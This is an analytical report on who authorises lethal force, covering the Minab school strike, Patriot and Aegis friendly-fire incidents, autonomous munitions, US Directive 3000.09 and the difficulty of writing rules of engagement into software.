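Critics think the inspector general was too gentle. A former head of harm assessments at the centre called the report a "whitewash" (The Intercept, 2026). *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (Military Times, 2026) reports that Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, that the department was breaking the law. Driscoll said the Pentagon remained committed to reducing civilian harm and blamed some of the disruption on reorganisation.

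### Would a higher rank or a stricter rule have saved the school?

Delegating approval to junior officers is the least convincing explanation for the strike on Minab. The building was on a list prepared for the opening day, when commanders had the most reason to review targets closely, and there is no public evidence that an unusually junior officer approved it. A more senior person who saw the same entry would probably have approved it too.

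*The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes a British practice in which a legal adviser says whether a force could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser says whether it should. Both would have advised on a naval facility.

A lower limit on civilian casualties might not have helped either. If analysts believed that the building belonged to the Revolutionary Guard, they may have expected sailors inside rather than pupils. The Intercept (2026) reported that Hegseth promised "no stupid rules of engagement" two days after the strike, and his attitude may have affected how carefully people worked. But no one has identified a rule change that made the school a permissible target, and it was protected under both the old rules and the new ones.

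The rules on checking targets matter more. If commanders had made target vetting and a civilian-harm review compulsory, staff would have had two more chances to find the school. In September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence".

Haste probably made all of this worse. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first strike had shortened the time for finalising targets. Software contributed indirectly, because without Maven the staff might not have been able to prepare so many targets so quickly. The school was a fixed building, so another day of checking would have done little harm unless the plan depended on hitting it in the first hours.

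Bad data is therefore the best-supported cause of this strike. The error went uncaught because safeguards were missing and time was short, and perhaps also because people trusted the software. Public evidence doesn't show how much each of these factors mattered. One person checking the target thoroughly against a recent photograph might have caught the error despite the other problems.

The attack on the school in Minab also doesn't represent every civilian death in the campaign. The Iranian Red Crescent had counted more than 1,300 by 11 March, and most of the strikes that killed them have had far less scrutiny. On the same day as the school attack, another American strike scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and houses in the town of Lamerd and killed 22 people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The choice of weapon may have mattered more there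 than outdated target data. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that both attacks were war crimes.

The Pentagon has records that could answer more of these questions. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers say a general from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the Minab report in April and the command has held it since. In October, sources told Bloomberg that officials wanted to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). Maven's logs might show who opened the school's file, how long they looked at it and whether the screen displayed the age of the intelligence.

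## Who decides when an air-defence system has seconds to fire?

An air-defence crew can't take another day to check a target, as planners might have done before the strike on Minab. Iraq's Al Samoud missile flies for three to four minutes, according to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004). The crew gets only part of that time, because the radar has to find the missile first and the interceptor needs time to reach it.

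Commanders therefore make most of the decision beforehand. They decide what counts as hostile, which command level may order a shot, how freely crews may fire and how much the computer may do by itself.

### Orders given before anything appears on the radar

In an American-led campaign, most of the authority to engage belongs to an area air defence commander, usually the general who runs the air component. Under the U.S. Army's air-defence manual (2020), Army officers command a battery's soldiers, but the area commander controls when they fire because their missiles fly through airspace that other forces are using. The area commander can delegate engagement authority to a region, a battalion, a battery or a single team, and can choose different levels for ballistic missiles, drones, aeroplanes and helicopters.

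The area commander also sets a weapons control status, which limits what crews may fire at.

| Status | Identified as hostile | Unknown | Identified as friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Only in self-defence or on a higher order | Only in self-defence or on a higher order | No |
| Weapons tight (the normal status) | Yes | No | No |
| Weapons free | Yes | Yes | No |

The fighters that took off from Andrews on 11 September 2001 were under "weapons free". By the manual's definition, their pilots could have fired at any aircraft not identified as friendly.

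Crews keep the right of self-defence under all three statuses. Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, a unit's instructions determine whether that right extends to defending others. A battery on weapons hold might therefore be allowed to fire to protect itself but not to protect the town behind it.

Since the status depends on how someone has labelled the aircraft, the power to identify it matters almost as much as the power to shoot. Senior headquarters usually keep both powers for long-range missiles and delegate both for short-range ones. Identification can be positive, for example by sight or with "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a device that answers a coded radio query. It can also rely on procedure, such as requiring friendly aircraft to fly home along a certain corridor at a set height and time, so that crews on the ground know what to expect.

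Commanders publish criteria for calling something hostile. An aeroplane may qualify if it begins an attack, seems to be in a position to attack or doesn't give a friendly code. A drone may qualify by watching friendly troops, and a ballistic missile by its trajectory.

Under centralised control, an air-defence battery needs approval from a higher echelon for each engagement. Under decentralised control, it can fire within its orders while the higher echelon watches and steps in if two batteries are about to shoot at the same target or one is about to shoot at a friendly aircraft.

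A battery that loses all voice, data and text contact switches to what the Army calls autonomous operations, which means it is cut off from headquarters, not that a computer is firing. The battery's commander takes full responsibility but gets no wider permission to shoot. The last rules of engagement and weapons control status it received still apply, so a battery on weapons tight must not fire on unknown aircraft. But it has to identify aircraft without outside help, and nobody outside the battery can tell it to stop firing.

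Some air-defence weapons have to fire too quickly for their crews to ask permission by radio, even when the radio works. The Army therefore lets the lowest level of command the rules allow decide when to fire Avenger, a short-range missile system, and the guns that shoot down rockets and mortar shells.

### Who fires, the operator or the computer?

In a manual system, operators carry out each step of an engagement. Patriot, an American air-defence missile system that entered service in 1984, automates many of these steps. According to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, its software evaluates which tracks are hostile and in what order to attack them. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only on the operator's command, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it. The operator can also block automatic fire at a particular target with an "engage hold"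 order.

The firing mode is separate from the link to headquarters. A battery can be in semi-automatic mode, with a person giving the command to fire, even when it is cut off from headquarters, and it can be in automatic mode even when communications are perfect.

Operators set the mode, but Army guidance and their commanders determine which one they use. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how that guidance changed. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and later led the Army's study of its accidents.

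Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where far more traffic can confuse it, and the original guidance was that crews should not use automatic mode. They used it anyway against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, because those engagements were too fast and complex for a person to direct. According to Hawley, the Army trusted the system too much after the war, then reduced both the training and the experience of its crews.

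### A battery cut off from headquarters

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members.

The soldiers had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. The track met every criterion for such a missile, so they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

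Several safeguards had already failed by then. FlightGlobal reports that the Tornado's IFF had probably lost power, although it seemed to the crew to be working. The battery was operating autonomously because vital parts of its communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf. The Cove, an Australian Army website, explains that the criteria in Patriot's software were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world. A ministerial statement in Hansard (2004) also lists the broad criteria as a contributory factor.

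The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. According to its summary, copied in the forum thread *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, the Army trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". If the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it. The board also blamed the rules of engagement, which weren't robust enough to protect a misclassified friendly aircraft.

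A working link to headquarters might have helped, since someone there could have known that a Tornado was on its way home. But the self-defence rule let the crew fire without asking anyone, so they might not have used the link in time.

Accounts differ on whether a person or the computer fired. The British summary says the crew launched the missile. The MIT slides, dated the day before the British report came out, say people believed the year's Patriot shoot-downs happened in automatic mode, and Hawley implies the same. The British account is better evidence because it comes from an official inquiry. The difference may not have mattered much, because a person who has one minute to decide and has learned to trust the computer's label provides little independent check on it.

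### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before each shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone made it ready. In effect, whoever ordered the launchers back to ready decided whether to fire.

According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference then caused a Patriot radar to report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either didn't know or had forgotten, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18 near where the missile should have been, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft, killing the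 pilot.

A person at a higher echelon had therefore taken part in this decision, with working communications, and that involvement made things worse. The tactical director had the authority to engage and used it without realising.

An Army board recommended an official reprimand for him because he hadn't stopped the engagement after launch, although the board thought there was enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers this hindsight and thinks the crews in both accidents did what the Army had trained them to do. Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he has some interest in showing that the accidents were predictable, but the British board's criticism of the training supports his view.

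In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 south of Najaf, and the pilot fired first. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that the pilot disabled the battery with an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. An expert told the newspaper that the pilot may have thought the radar was Iraqi.

After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force required Patriot units to get approval from an Air Force controller for every shot, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this put Patriot out of action, because a ballistic missile would often have landed before the approval came. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the rule was never tested. He writes that similar restrictions still applied in 2017. The Army's 2020 manual nevertheless treats self-defence as part of all rules of engagement.

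### When a crew rejects the right answer

People accepted a false label in both Patriot shoot-downs, but the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes apparently overrode a correct one in July 1988, when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, and the crew, under extreme stress, replaced this with a wrong judgement of their own. Kahn and colleagues give this account in a single sentence and cite earlier work by Kahn instead of the Navy's investigation.

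Work instead blames the mistake on the overload the ship's commanders faced, as they were dealing with enemy aircraft and gunboats at the same time, close to a commercial air route. He thinks software that combined the data better might have prevented it.

The two explanations can both be true, since overloaded people are more likely to miss or dismiss a correct reading. But they suggest different remedies. If Aegis already had the correct reading, better software would have helped only by making that reading harder to ignore.

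If Kahn and colleagues are right, the Vincennes crew would have spared the airliner had they believed their system. The Patriot crew needed to doubt theirs to spare the Tornado, so a general instruction either to trust the machine or to distrust it would have prevented only one of the two accidents. Both crews needed independent evidence, such as a flight plan or a call to someone with another radar, and enough time to use it.

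### Faulty links in the Red Sea

In December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier it was protecting and narrowly missed another. The first jet's two crew members ejected and survived. The carrier had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen that day, and the Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles.

Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) summarises the Navy's investigation. For weeks, IFF and the data link between the ships and jets had kept failing. On the night itself, the link was down for about three hours. People on the Gettysburg thought all the friendly aircraft had landed, and the two returning jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The crew believed the link and IFF were working, so they gave too much weight to the missing "friendly" label. Someone then misidentified a jet as an anti-ship missile.

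Other people could have intervened. The carrier group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the missile was supposed to be, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, an officer on duty, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The cruiser had fired both missiles within about a minute. The crew of the second jet watched one missile follow their aircraft until the missile's motor burned out and it passed a plane's length or two behind them.

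The wording of the order would also have mattered, because in the Army's manual "cease fire" stops further shots at a target but lets missiles already in the air continue, while "hold fire" also requires the crew to stop those missiles if they can.

Janes reports that the Navy blamed a shortage of joint training and the cruiser's lack of "forceful backup", which roughly means people willing to challenge a mistaken captain. A press report carried by Ubiratã Online quotes the investigators' conclusion that the decisions to shoot "were wrong", given all the information available to the captain. The Navy removed him from command in January 2025. The same report mentions that a German warship mistakenly fired at an American Reaper drone in February 2024. A fault in the ship's radar kept the missiles from reaching the drone.

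On the third day of the war with Iran, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defences and says the cause is under investigation. Unnamed sources told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. If they are right, a pilot made the error rather than a missile battery in automatic mode.

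### The case for automatic fire

Work defends automatic modes as a way to cope with raids that would overwhelm human operators. Hawley criticises Patriot, but he also accepts that people can't direct each step of an engagement with a ballistic missile.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crew has 60 seconds to fire before an interceptor can no longer reach its target, and an operator needs 15 seconds to check each track. One operator can check four tracks in that time. If twelve missiles arrive together, the crew must either fire at the other eight without checking them or let them through. More operators would help, but only if each had a separate share of the tracks and they didn't need to consult one another.

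Automatic fire is also less dangerous during a large raid, because most tracks that look like missiles are missiles. This would be true, for example, of software that recognises 99 per cent of ballistic missiles and mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile.

| | Heavy raid | Quiet day |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy missiles | 40 | 1 |
| Friendly flights | 100 | 1,000 |
| Missiles correctly labelled | 39.6 | 0.99 |
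| Friendly flights labelled as missiles | 0.1 | 1 |
| Share of "missile" labels that are wrong | 0.3% | 50% |

With the same software, an automatic shot is almost always right in the raid but right at most half the time on the quiet day, when a person also has time to look at each track. The error rate in the 2003 invasion of Iraq fell between the two. Patriot units made eleven engagements, and two of them, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft.

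As Work points out, crews can quickly switch Patriot and Aegis back to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby. Switching is easiest if missiles and friendly aircraft arrive at different times, but in Iraq and the Red Sea they were in the air together.

Commanders could instead allow automatic fire at ballistic missiles and require a person's approval for aircraft. This would protect an aircraft only if the system recognised it as one. It wouldn't have protected the F/A-18 over Iraq, because the system had classified it as a ballistic missile.

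A human supervisor is supposed to catch such errors. The Army now teaches Patriot crews to question the system's labels and has increased oversight of decisions to fire. But Hawley says training is still too short. An Army general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley doubts that even a well-trained person can watch a screen for hours and then judge correctly within a minute.

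Some precautions can be taken before that minute begins. Before the invasion, the Army could have narrowed Patriot's criteria to the missiles Iraq had, which is partly a question of how to write rules into software. It could also have kept the battery in Kuwait out of operation until its communications equipment arrived, though that would have left a gap in the defences against Iraqi missiles.

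## Who decides when a munition selects its own target?

An air-defence crew can switch its launchers back to manual control when friendly aircraft come near. A crew that sends a munition to search for targets 70 miles away may not be able to intervene, because the enemy can jam the radio link and some munitions have no link at all. The commander therefore has to set any limits on the attack before launch. How much choice of target those limits leave to the munition depends on the weapon.

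### How far the human choice reaches

A guided weapon sent to a specific target leaves the least doubt about who made the decision. The first one that the United States mass-produced was the Mk-24 "Fido", a torpedo that aircraft began dropping on German submarines in May 1943. The crew chose the submarine. According to Work, the torpedo then used underwater microphones to locate it by sound and follow it.

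A drone's operator usually picks a target on the video and steers the drone towards it. If jamming then cuts the link, onboard software can finish the attack. Tan gives the example of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (one that waits over an area before attacking). Early versions could pursue a selected target without a link, although operators normally piloted them until the final dive.

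The drones that Ukraine used against Russian bomber bases in June 2025 could likewise adjust their course after losing the signal. Operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens, but Tan writes that the drones could also identify and prioritise targets, so the software may have made part of the choice. An operator who loses the link cannot call off the attack if an ambulance pulls up beside the target.

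Other weapons select targets of a set type within a set area. The CBU-105, which US forces used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, releases 40 small munitions over a group of armoured vehicles, ideally within an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet. Each munition finds and attacks a vehicle by itself. The aircrew knows an armoured column is below but doesn't choose which vehicle each munition hits. If a bus is stuck in the column, the sensors have to distinguish it from a tank.

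A loitering munition that searches for targets needs even less from the operator, who may not know whether there is a target in the area. Israel's Harpy has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters since the early 1990s. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence called an autonomous loitering munition. It can reportedly use AI to select and attack targets without contact with an operator. Ukraine, at war with Russia, isn't a neutral source. Even if the V2U has this ability, that doesn't show how often Russian crews let it choose its targets.

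| Weapon | Example | What a person chooses | What the weapon's software or sensors determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided weapon sent to a named target | Fido, 1943 | The submarine | The course to it |
| Drone that loses its link | Ukrainian drones at Russian air bases, 2025 | The target or group of targets | The last part of the flight, and perhaps which target in the group |
| Weapon that picks among targets in a set area | CBU-105, 2003 | A group of vehicles in a known place | Which vehicles to hit |
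| Searching loitering munition | Harpy, 1990s, and reportedly V2U, 2025 | A type of target, an area and a time limit | Whether anything there is a target, and which one to hit |

Outsiders can find it hard to tell how a force used a particular weapon. A 2021 UN report discussed the Libyan government's use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against supply convoys and retreating fighters. The drones had no data connection to their operators, and some analysts concluded that they were fully autonomous. The manufacturer disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes.

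A force can also choose to use less autonomy than a weapon offers. The US company Anduril marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on each target. Tan concludes that a weapon is autonomous partly because someone has chosen to let it act alone. Whoever is allowed to make that choice therefore holds some of the authority to engage targets.

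### Approving the launch

In the missile-launcher example from the first section, the task force commander approved a strike on one long vehicle that analysts had identified, 300 metres from the nearest house. If the commander sends a searching munition instead, the order specifies a description of the launcher, an area around the village and a time limit. No analyst confirms that the vehicle under the trees is a launcher before the munition dives at it, and no crew is watching in case a school bus stops there.

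The person who approves the launch with those limits now makes the decision to engage. Whoever added the launcher to the munition's library of permitted targets, perhaps months earlier, also made part of that decision.

Work accepts this. He considers human judgement sufficient if the weapon's choice of target follows directly from a person's deliberate decision to carry out a lawful attack. He adds that this person must know enough about the weapon's likely performance, the intended target and the surroundings, including whether civilians are present. This condition is easy to meet when the target is a submarine in deep water but much harder to meet on a public road, where the person approving the launch has to predict who will drive past while the weapon searches.

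American weapons designers have kept this prediction manageable by limiting what the weapon may attack, where it may search and for how long. CAPTOR, introduced in 1979, was a torpedo anchored to the deep ocean floor that released itself when its sonar detected a hostile submarine. It could wait there without further human decision, but it ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew which areas to avoid.

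A weapon has to search a larger area if its target moves. In the early 1980s the US Navy introduced a version of the Tomahawk missile that flew to a ship's estimated position and, if the ship wasn't there, searched the area it could have reached since launch. On land, tanks that drive at 30 kilometres an hour for 20 minutes could be anywhere within a circle of about 314 square kilometres. After ten minutes the circle would be a quarter of that size, so a faster report of the tanks' position means that a weapon has to search past fewer other vehicles.

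The Pentagon once judged such a search too risky. After the 1991 Gulf War, it developed a weapon called LOCAAS to hunt for mobile missile launchers. LOCAAS could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its target library. The tests succeeded, but according to Work, defence leaders never put it into service because they worried about unintended engagements, especially if the search covered a larger area or lasted longer. A data link would have let an operator intervene, but it would have raised the weapon's cost and given the enemy something to attack.

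The longer a munition searches, the more likely it is to attack a civilian vehicle, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the launcher it was sent to destroy has already left, and the munition passes one civilian vehicle a minute. It mistakes 5 per cent of civilian vehicles for its target and attacks the first vehicle it accepts. The chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle is 1 − 0.95^*n* after *n* minutes, or 40 per cent after ten minutes and 79 per cent after thirty. An officer who extends the time limit from ten minutes to thirty nearly doubles the risk with the same weapon.

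### The same weapon among different traffic

The mix of vehicles matters as much as their number. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a munition's seeker (the sensor and software that find the target) accepts 90 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly accepts 5 per cent of civilian ones. With *M* military and *C* civilian vehicles in the area, the expected civilian share of the accepted targets is:

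0.05*C* ÷ (0.05*C* + 0.90*M*)

| Vehicles in the area | Military vehicles accepted | Civilian vehicles accepted | Civilian share of accepted targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 military, 10 civilian | 45 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 10 military, 90 civilian | 9 | 4.5 | 33% |
| 1 military, 99 civilian | 0.9 | 4.95 | 85% |

The same accuracy gives very different results depending on the mix of vehicles, as it did with missile labels in a heavy raid and on a quiet day. Among the 50 military vehicles, the munition is almost always right, and a commander in a tank battle might reasonably use it. Where there is one military vehicle in heavy traffic, most of the vehicles it accepts are civilian. Half of the accepted targets would be civilian if there were 18 civilian vehicles for each military one, which is a low ratio for a main road in peacetime.

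Better software helps, but to bring the civilian share down to 1 per cent in the last case, the seeker could wrongly accept only about one civilian vehicle in 11,000, instead of one in 20.

A policing mission usually resembles the last case, or a harder one. A man planning an attack in his own country may drive an ordinary hired van. A seeker can't identify the van as a target by its type, because the threat comes from the man's plan. Police also need the chance to stop or arrest him before they use deadly force, and a munition that attacks as soon as it recognises a target doesn't give them that chance.

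The example assumes that error rates are the same everywhere, but they may vary, because an enemy can disguise a tank as a lorry, and bad weather or smoke can hide the differences between vehicles. It also assumes that errors are independent. If the seeker mistakes one model of farm lorry for a rocket launcher, it may accept every lorry of that model in the district as a target, so the error rate near a farm could be far above the 5 per cent average.

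Counting vehicles also leaves out how much harm each mistake does, since a full bus and an empty car each count as one error. The 90 per cent can include mistakes too, because the law protects military ambulances and the crew of a tank may be trying to surrender.

People make identification errors too. Work cites an analysis which found that misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan, and people made most of those mistakes. He expects AI to reduce such errors. An analyst with the same error rates as the seeker would do as badly in heavy traffic if she had to judge each vehicle from a single picture. But she could follow a doubtful vehicle, ask for another sensor or wait until it stopped. A fair test would compare the munition with a person who had those options.

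Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that we can rarely judge whether using a system is permissible from the system alone, because the context and the limits on its use usually matter far more. The vehicle example supports them, since knowing that a seeker is "95 per cent accurate" doesn't help a commander much without a count of what else is on the road.

### Which echelon should approve it?

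If the risk of launching a munition that searches for its own target depends on what it might encounter, the authority to launch it should depend on that as well. NATO's sample matrix assigns authority mainly by type of target, which works when someone has already found and identified the target. For a searching munition, the matrix would also need to specify the search area and time limit.

A battalion commander might be free to launch a munition that selects its own target into open country that civilians have left, for up to 15 minutes and against tanks only. If the area included a main road, the same commander might need approval from the corps, which has more drones to check the traffic. The approval should also expire, because a road that was empty at dawn may be full of families by noon after a rumour that the enemy is coming.

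This would fit practice in Ukraine, where the commander responsible for an area may attack valid targets there or delegate that authority in advance. That commander is also more likely than a distant headquarters to know which farms are still inhabited. But a munition may drift or search past the edge of one commander's area into another's, so neighbouring units would need to agree on the boundary before launch.

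As with other strikes, referring the launch upwards helps only if someone there can improve the plan. A corps headquarters can send a drone to look first, shrink the area or refuse, but it can't make the seeker more accurate. In the case with one military vehicle among 99 civilian ones, a minister would know no more than a lieutenant about which vehicle the munition would select. No echelon should approve that launch, because 85 per cent of the accepted targets would be civilian whoever approved it.

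### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on such weapons is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012. An official quoted by DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme, called the 2023 version "a clarification, not a major change".

The directive defines three categories of weapon system. An autonomous system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator once someone has activated it. An operator-supervised system does the same, but is designed so that an operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous system is intended to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

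Under the directive, a target group has to be a specific group, such as a certain formation of enemy tanks. A type of target, such as one model of tank, doesn't qualify. The CBU-105 therefore counts as semi-autonomous when a crew drops it on a column the crew has found, but a munition that searches a valley for any tank of a given model is autonomous.

The category can also depend on how people use the weapon. A homing missile that finds its target only after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if the crew uses tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the chosen target when it switches on. The same missile fired carelessly into a busy strait may home in on a ferry.

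Tan describes a case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation it spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The definition doesn't settle whether the swarm may then look for them one by one. If the swarm does, its software can't necessarily tell a tank that belonged to the formation from another of the same model, so in effect it is searching for a type of tank.

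Autonomous weapons normally need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before entering service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment the second. Among other things, they check that the weapon can complete its attack within the intended time and area, and that it will stop or ask an operator if it can't. They also check that its design and planned use account for the risk to bystanders, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

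Four kinds of weapon don't need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against urgent or massed attacks, and select only equipment as targets
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, also against equipment only
- weapons that use non-lethal and non-physical means, such as jamming, against equipment

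A ship's automatic defence against missiles can thus avoid the review, but a gun that selects people as targets can't, even if it guards a base. A drone with an autonomous attack mode needs the review even if crews usually leave that mode off. The directive excludes mines, so it wouldn't cover CAPTOR, a mine that selected its own targets.

The officials approve a kind of weapon for a kind of use, not each launch. A modified version needs a new review if its intended surroundings or targets differ substantially from those approved, and regional commanders may not use a weapon outside the exemptions without specific approval. In the vehicle example, a commander who has run out of other munitions shouldn't turn to a seeker approved for desert battles to attack targets in a city. The directive leaves commanders and the rules of engagement to determine whether a captain or a general may launch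 the weapon.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design leave people "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase it doesn't define. According to Tan, the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with the surroundings.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons neither bans them nor requires a "human in the loop", although many people assume it requires a person to approve each target. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made this point before the 2023 revision, which added neither rule. In Tan's reading, the US military does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, though the Pentagon hasn't said so directly.

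Work uses the CBU-105 to defend the flexible wording. Its 40 munitions strike within seconds of their release, so requiring a person to approve each hit would take 40 operators, each watching one munition. He warns that commanders might then use unguided weapons instead, which could kill more civilians. This is a good argument against requiring approval for every hit on a known column of tanks, but it is much weaker for a munition that searches for half an hour, because one operator could often check the single target it finds if the link still worked.

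The wording is too vague for outsiders to tell what would breach it. The directive asks developers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" and says this doesn't mean the lowest possible risk. It gives no figure, so it doesn't settle whether a civilian share of 1 per cent or 5 per cent would be acceptable.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) wants such waivers to be limited and the reviews to be transparent, and objects that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones. Congress has since required notice of waivers, according to the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

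### The revision ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise these rules and ordered a review every year. President Trump signed it on 5 June, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, so the deadline was 3 September. It is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has issued the new text, and the rules described above are those of 2023.

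The memorandum gives conflicting signs of what will change. It says that "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI, which suggests a lighter review. But it also calls for AI systems to respect the chain of command and be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can monitor or correct a munition that has lost its link. The new directive could accept limits on area and time as a substitute for monitoring and correction, or it could require a link for some missions and accept that the enemy may jam it.

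CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Otherwise, a system could choose a target and pass it to an ordinary guided missile, and a policy that covered only the missile would miss the most important choice.

Tan would keep most of the directive but clarify how narrowly an operator must define a target group. This seemingly small change could shift a great deal of authority from senior reviewers to the officer who approves the launch. If the Pentagon decided that "all tanks in this valley" was a specific group, a searching munition could count as semi-autonomous and avoid the senior review, and that officer might be the first person to consider what else was in the valley.

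## Can rules of engagement be written into software?

A munition that searches for its own targets has a few rules in its software about what to attack, where and until when. Rules of engagement cover much more, and commanders and lawyers write them for people to interpret.

A simple rule might allow forces to engage a vehicle only if it is positively identified as hostile, it is outside the protected zone and no civilians are present. A soldier can understand this rule in one reading, but a programmer has to turn it into conditions that software can check against data.

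### From a sentence to a set of checks

Suppose the protected zone covers everything within 500 metres of a hospital. The programmer might write four checks:

1. The object matches a listed type of vehicle with at least 95 per cent confidence.
2. It is hostile.
3. Its coordinates are more than 500 metres from the hospital.
4. No sensor has detected a civilian within 100 metres of it in the last 30 seconds.

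Somebody had to choose the 95 per cent, the 100 metres and the 30 seconds, because the commander's sentence contained none of them.

The third check is the easiest to code. But a truck 510 metres from the hospital passes it even if bomb fragments would reach the hospital grounds, so the programmer has to ask whether the commander's distance limit applies to the vehicle or to the weapon's effects.

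The fourth is harder, because a camera can't see into a house and detecting no civilians doesn't mean that none are present. The software therefore needs to be able to answer "unknown" as well as "yes" or "no". If "unknown" blocks the attack, the unit can hardly ever fire in a village. If it doesn't, the rule protects civilians much less than the commander intended.

The second check may be impossible. In a tank battle, "hostile" can simply mean an enemy tank. But at a checkpoint, a car speeding towards the gate may contain a bomber or a man taking his wife to hospital, and radar would measure the same speed and direction for both.

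| Part of a rule | What software can check | What calls for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Whether the target lies outside a boundary | Whether the boundary still makes sense after refugees have moved |
| Time | Whether the permission has expired | Whether the situation changed before it expired |
| Class | Whether the object matches a listed type | Whether this one is carrying the wounded |
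| Confidence | Whether a score exceeds a threshold | Whether the score means much in today's fog |
| Hostile intent | Speed, direction, a visible weapon | Why the person is behaving this way |
| Proportionality | Whether expected casualties are below a limit | Whether the harm is excessive for this military advantage |
| Surrender | Raised hands or a white flag, if a sensor sees them | Whether a wounded or trapped soldier is trying to give up |

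Software could refer everything in the last column to a person, but only if it can detect that the question has come up. For example, if its sensors miss a surrender, it won't stop the engagement.

### Ten conditions for shooting down a missile

Ballistic missile defence is well suited to coded rules because there is little time to decide, nobody is on board the target and sensors can measure much of what matters. In a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Rules of Engagement Policies Automation for Ballistic Missile Defense System*, the US Navy officer Sanders (2009) designed a unit that would apply such rules automatically.

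The unit would compare sensor data with its stored rules and a description of known weapons and forces, then produce one of three results: "Shoot", "Don't Shoot" or "Wait". People could override it but otherwise wouldn't take part. Sanders proposed ten conditions for shooting, including these:

- Three sources have supplied data on the missile, or two if an authorised operator approves.
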